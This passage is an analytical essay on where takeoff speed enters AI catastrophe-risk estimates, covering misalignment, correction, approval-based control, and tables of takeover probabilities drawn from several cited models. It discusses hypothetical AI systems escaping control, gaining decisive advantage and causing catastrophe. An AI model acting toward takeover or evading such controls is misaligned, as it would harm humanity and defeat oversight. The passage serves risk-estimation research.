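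AI could easily speed up repair less than it speeds up everything else. EleutherAI estimated from Anthropic's audits that a known kind of misbehavior takes about four months to fall by half, and assumed that AI labor doubles every five months. Dividing five by four gives roughly the model's repair rate of 1.27 per unit of growth. If AI labor doubled twice as fast and repairs took as long as before, the rate would be about 0.63. If half of misbehavior were still detected, the share repaired would fall from 28% to about 19%. EleutherAI found that a repair rate below its central value leads to full takeover in the model. If AI speeds up repair as much as everything else, the rate stays at 1.27 and takeoff speed doesn't affect the estimate.

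So the model can't show that takeoff speed is unimportant. EleutherAI assumes conditions that would make it unimportant, and leaves out policy responses, which are among the processes most likely to run at human speed. On the central path, the uncooperative share passes 10% when AI labor is ten times human labor, about 1.4 years after the two are equal. If AI labor grew twice as fast, the path would be the same, but governments would have about eight months to respond.

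Of the estimates here, this one comes closest to keeping misalignment and correction separate. Leakage belongs mostly to the misalignment premise, and detection and repair mostly to the correction premise. But the fixes that remove existing uncooperative behavior also stop some leakage from reaching new systems. Slower repair can therefore legitimately raise the probability of both premises, provided the estimator counts new systems under misalignment and systems already in use under correction.

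### A formula with no place for speed

None of the four probabilities in *The Economics of p(doom)* (arrival, takeover, misalignment and non-corrigibility) is a function of takeoff speed. Time enters the formula only through the deadline by which transformative AI must arrive. In their text, the economists Growiec and Prettner do list short timelines and competition between companies among six reasons why alignment is hard, and this time pressure would raise the probability of misalignment.

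It is less obvious where the correction premise fits. Corrigibility here concerns whether an AI that has already taken over can revise its goals when they turn out to be wrong. People can no longer intervene by then, so noticing a misaligned AI and stopping it in time would lower the probability of takeover rather than affect corrigibility. A fast takeoff that left governments too little time to do this would raise that probability.

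Where speed enters can matter a great deal even when the total hardly differs. Growiec and Prettner made up sets of values that roughly reproduce the totals of well-known people, and warn readers not to attribute the separate values to them. The table takes three of these sets and adds 20 percentage points, for a faster takeoff, to either misalignment or takeover:

| Arrival, takeover, misalignment, non-corrigibility | Total risk | With misalignment 20 points higher | With takeover 20 points higher |
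|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 18.8% | 21.3% | 26.3% |
| 100%, 30%, 30%, 50% | 19.5% | 22.5% | 32.5% |
| 100%, 80%, 10%, 10% | 15.2% | 29.6% | 19.0% |

In the last row, takeover is already likely and nearly all the safety comes from alignment, so a change in misalignment almost doubles the risk. In the second row, people are safe mainly because AI probably won't take over, so the change in takeover matters far more than the change in misalignment.

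A takeover can also cause faster growth. Growiec and Prettner argue that explosive economic growth requires an AI takeover, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. If they are right, a forecast of explosive growth already assumes a takeover, so estimators shouldn't count the forecast as a separate reason to expect one.

### Fast takeoff as a chain of conditions

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) divides a fast AI catastrophe into six conditions. It defines "fast" as minutes to a couple of weeks, so a year-long takeoff would count as slow.

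| Condition | What it requires for a fast catastrophe | Nearest part of a two-premise estimate |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | A superintelligent AI exists | An earlier premise |
| T2 | The AI already has the knowledge it needs, or T3 must be true | Speed |
| T3 | It quickly acquires any missing knowledge | Speed |
| T4 | It quickly gains control of something that could cause a catastrophe | Correction |
| T5 | Its knowledge and control together are enough to cause one | Follows from the earlier conditions |
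| T6 | It quickly uses that ability to do so | Misalignment |

Luuk gives no probabilities, but argues that T3 often fails when the AI needs physical experiments, which take time however intelligent it is. Institutions can also make T4 fail by requiring independent approval for dangerous actions.

An estimator who uses this chain alongside a correction premise could count those approvals twice. Suppose the approvals stop the AI in 60% of cases, so T4 is true in the other 40%. If the estimator then gives failed correction a probability of 40% because someone might refuse approval, the product is 16%. But if T4 is true, the approvals have already failed, so correction is certain to fail and the answer is 40%, unless something else could stop the AI, such as a shutdown after it gains control.

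Treating the whole chain as the probability of a fast takeoff can cause a larger error. Suppose T1 and T5 are certain, the AI has or quickly gains enough knowledge in 50% of cases, and T4 and T6 each have a probability of 40%. The product is 8%, which is the probability of catastrophe by this route. Multiplying it again by 40% for misalignment and 40% for failed correction would give 1.3%. To avoid this, the estimator can keep T2 and T3 as questions about speed, move T4 into the correction premise, and move T6 into the misalignment premise.

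Luuk also simulated agents of different intelligence searching for useful discoveries. In a digital setting with quick tests, a superintelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one. When Luuk added mandatory delays at ten important points, its advantage fell to 2.8 times, because the delays added the same amount of time to both searches. If one agent needs 86 days and another needs 10, for example, making both wait 32 more days reduces the ratio from 8.6 to 2.8. The simulation is too abstract to show how long real approvals would hold up an AI, but it illustrates that delays of a fixed length can protect people by slowing the AI or endanger them by slowing the repair of a known fault.

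An older model, from *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016), treats takeoff as a necessary step. A "seed AI" improves itself, leading to a takeoff that produces superintelligence. The superintelligence then gains a decisive advantage over humanity and uses it to cause a catastrophe. Correction could prevent the AI from gaining that advantage, and alignment could prevent the AI from misusing it. Takeoff either happens or doesn't in this model, so the steps alone don't show how a two-year takeoff would differ from a two-month one.

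An estimate that treated a *fast* takeoff as a necessary step would also leave out risk. In the earlier example with a total of 20.7%, it would include the 14.4 percentage points from fast takeoffs but omit the 6.3 from slow ones.

### Asking for forecasts under different scenarios

Forecasters can also estimate the total risk for each speed directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey that asked AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for the probability of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population, both from any source and directly caused by AI. For many questions, respondents had to consider specific scenarios of AI progress.

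This kind of question avoids multiplying premises, but it doesn't show why a forecaster's answers differ between scenarios. A catastrophe caused by AI may involve misuse instead of misalignment, and permanent disempowerment might not kill 10% of humanity. If a scenario states what AI can do by a certain date, it also doesn't distinguish a takeoff that starts early from one that is short.

The survey asked separately whether a major government would restrict the release of an AI model. A question like that could help separate the premises if forecasters answered it for both a fast and a slow takeoff, assuming in both cases that misaligned systems were already in use. Their answers would show how much they expect speed to affect one form of correction, though a restriction could still come too late or fail to work.

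### Where each estimate places speed

| Estimate | Measure of time or speed | Where it acts | Main result | Can one separate misalignment from correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | Time for safety work, together with political will | Total takeover risk | 7% under Plan A, 75% under Plan E | No |
| Gan | Length of takeoff in months | One hazard covering unintended goals and escape from control | 75% in 18 months, 4.1% in 69 months | Not without further estimates |
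| EleutherAI | Growth in AI labor; calendar speed cancels out | Nowhere, unless a process such as repair runs on calendar time | Uncooperative share settles at about 25% | Mostly, though fixes affect both |
| *The Economics of p(doom)* | None, apart from a deadline for AI's arrival | An estimator could add it to misalignment, takeover or both | Illustrative totals from 0.01% to 95% | Partly; human correction is inside the takeover probability |
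| Luuk | Whether each step takes at most a couple of weeks | Gaining knowledge, gaining control and using them | No probabilities | Yes, if T4 and T6 replace the two premises |
| Barrett and Baum | Takeoff as an event that happens or does not | A step before decisive advantage | A sequence of five steps | Partly, through the last two steps |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Scenarios of AI progress | Total risk of catastrophe | Separate forecasts for different scenarios | Only with additional questions |
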